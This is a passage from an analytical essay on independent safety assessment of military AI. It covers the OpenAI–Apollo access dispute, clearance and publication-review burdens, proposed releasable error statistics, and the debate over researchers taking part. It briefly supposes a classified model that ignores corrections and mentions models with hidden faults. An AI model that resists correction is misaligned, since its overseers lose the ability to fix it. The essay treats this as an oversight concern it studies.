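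Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

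By early December Apollo was in dispute with OpenAI. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

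A company that grants access voluntarily can narrow it later, and an assessor's main protection is the right to disclose that it has done so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this right an essential part of the pilot. The public learned of a dispute less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme.

### What a classified version would need

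The Pentagon could place assessors beside its AI testers on similar terms. The assessors would need clearances, a secure workplace and a formal decision that they need to know how the models perform. The agreement would have to list the records they could see, including real requests, error reports and each model's version history. Otherwise officials could withhold individual files by deciding that the assessors didn't need them.

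Officials would have to review the assessors' reports for secrets, so the agreement should set a deadline and let the assessors describe in general terms what officials removed. The full report should also go to bodies with legal power over the agency, such as the armed services committees in Congress. White's refusal shows what happens without such a right. If the assessors and the agency disagreed about access, someone outside the office that buys the models should decide.

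Requiring clearances would exclude many good researchers, because the US government normally grants them only to citizens. Clearances also restrict what researchers can publish afterwards. People who gain access to compartmented intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit related writing for review. The government is supposed to respond within 30 working days, and reviewers can demand changes. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had skipped the review, even though the government did not claim the book contained any secrets.

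Suppose an alignment researcher with a security clearance reads a secret account of a model that ignores corrections, and a year later finds the same fault in a public model. Before publishing, she might have to show reviewers that her paper relied only on the public model, whereas colleagues without clearances could publish the same result immediately.

A research group could reduce this drawback by seeking security clearances for only some of its members. The cleared members would study the classified system and ask officials to approve short, general descriptions of the problems they found. The rest of the group would work on those problems in public models. Anthropic and the NNSA worked in a similar way on their nuclear filter. The process takes time and loses some detail.

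### Facts that agencies could release

Researchers could choose better problems if agencies released a few facts that would be of little use to an enemy. The table proposes four.

| Fact | Use to researchers | Possible harm | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors of each type, with the number of requests | Shows which problems are common | Could show how much a command relies on AI | Yearly totals for the whole department, rounded |
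| How the agency tests models | Reveals missing tests | Could point an enemy to an untested weakness | Types of error, number of tests and who scored them, but no questions |
| Whether the supplier has retrained or replaced a model since its last test | Shows whether old results still apply | Could reveal when the agency updates its software | Yes or no, once a quarter |
| How often the agency refused an overseer's request for information | Shows whether anyone can check the other three | Could hint at a secret programme | A number, without the subject |

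The number of errors means little without the number of requests, because 40 errors in 10,000 requests is a much worse record than 40 in 10 million. The count would also depend on how hard people looked for errors. If users notice and report only one error in ten, 40 reports mean about 400 errors, and an agency that encouraged reporting would look worse than one that ignored the problem.

Agencies could estimate how often a model makes serious errors by checking a random sample of its answers. If experts with security clearances examined 1,000 answers and found 12 serious errors, the estimated rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. Publishing the sample size and the error count would reveal none of the requests. Researchers would learn more from these two numbers than from any number of voluntary reports, provided that the experts could recognise the errors.

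A yearly error rate for AI summaries seems no more sensitive than the figures intelligence agencies already publish each year on surveillance under Section 702 and on the software flaws they disclose. Officials could object that enemies combine small facts, and that China might learn from even an error rate how easily it could mislead American analysts. That is a reason to publish broad categories and to wait some months before doing so.

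Researchers would get the most from the answer about retraining, which is also the cheapest to provide.

### Whether researchers should take part

Khlaaf and West think much of this work could make military AI more dangerous. Officials may approve a system because it has a safety evaluation, without noticing that the evaluation did not test the system for its intended use. They compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft rather than certifying vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on general puzzles does not show that a model can identify targets.

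Khlaaf and West also object to who sets the limits on risk. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, argued that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the same as the risks of everyday life. No government has agreed on a comparable figure for military AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have instead set their own vague limits, such as promising that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

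Khlaaf and West would return to military test standards, under which engineers first verify that a system meets its safety requirements and then validate that it does its job in realistic conditions. The whole chain of software has to pass, because errors can build up from one step to the next. For example, they describe an Israeli program that estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones. Even a perfect language model would not have corrected that estimate, which missed children without phones and people whose batteries had run out.

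The approval of Skipjack and the hidden faults in Dubiński and colleagues' models both support Khlaaf and West's worry about false assurance. But Khlaaf and West do not identify a case in which officials deployed a dangerous system because of a public alignment test. Task Force Lima is weaker evidence because it shows only that the Pentagon liked the industry's way of testing.

Some of their technical claims are also too strong. They write that neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data, but in 2026 AI models helped find previously unknown weaknesses in widely used encryption. Models can still be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is enough to support their argument about war.

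They also reject human performance as a standard, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Officers trained to catch a tired analyst's mistakes may indeed miss a model's. But if analysts without AI make more serious mistakes than analysts with it, refusing to use the model could cost lives, so testers should measure the mistakes of both groups.

Applying traditional standards to a general-purpose model would take a lot of work. Suppose a command uses one for 20 kinds of task and wants no more than one serious error in 1,000 on each. It would need about 3,000 tests per task with no serious errors, or 60,000 in total. At five minutes per answer, marking them would take 5,000 hours. That would occupy about 31 people for a month, equal to two-thirds of the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office. The command would have to use the model for fewer tasks, keep each version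 for longer or accept weaker evidence. Khlaaf and West would presumably welcome the first two options.

Supporters of taking part in military AI work argue that the military will use AI anyway and needs people who understand how it fails. They often add that less careful people will do the work if careful people stay away. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulation, pointing out that armed forces around the world have complained of lacking the expertise to update their rules. They also warn that classified funding can stop university laboratories from publishing or working with foreign colleagues.

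The Pentagon's break with Anthropic supports the first half of that argument, since Maven kept using language models without Claude. It is harder to say whether the new suppliers were less careful, because nobody has published error rates for the old or new models.

Taking part gives researchers little say over how the military uses a model. According to a transcript quoted by Techdirt, Altman told OpenAI's staff in March 2026 that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Researchers who join hoping to stop particular operations will probably be disappointed. They have a better chance of improving the system. The NNSA's work with Anthropic produced a filter with measured results, and Sandia's engineers designed safer bombs long before they persuaded anyone to remove the old ones.

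The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of work. Khlaaf and West fear a general safety score for a model that somebody may later use for targeting. A test of one model on one military task, with a stated limit on errors and a list of what the testers did not examine, is close to what they recommend. Researchers can run such tests and still refuse to produce general safety scores.

Researchers who agree to assess secret deployments should also decide in advance what would make them leave. An assessor who may not tell the public that officials narrowed the test should not sign the agreement, because the agency could then use the assessor's name to vouch for something nobody checked. Researchers who object to the war itself have reason to stay out however good the terms are. They can still help by publishing methods and experiments that anyone can use, though they cannot choose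 who uses them.
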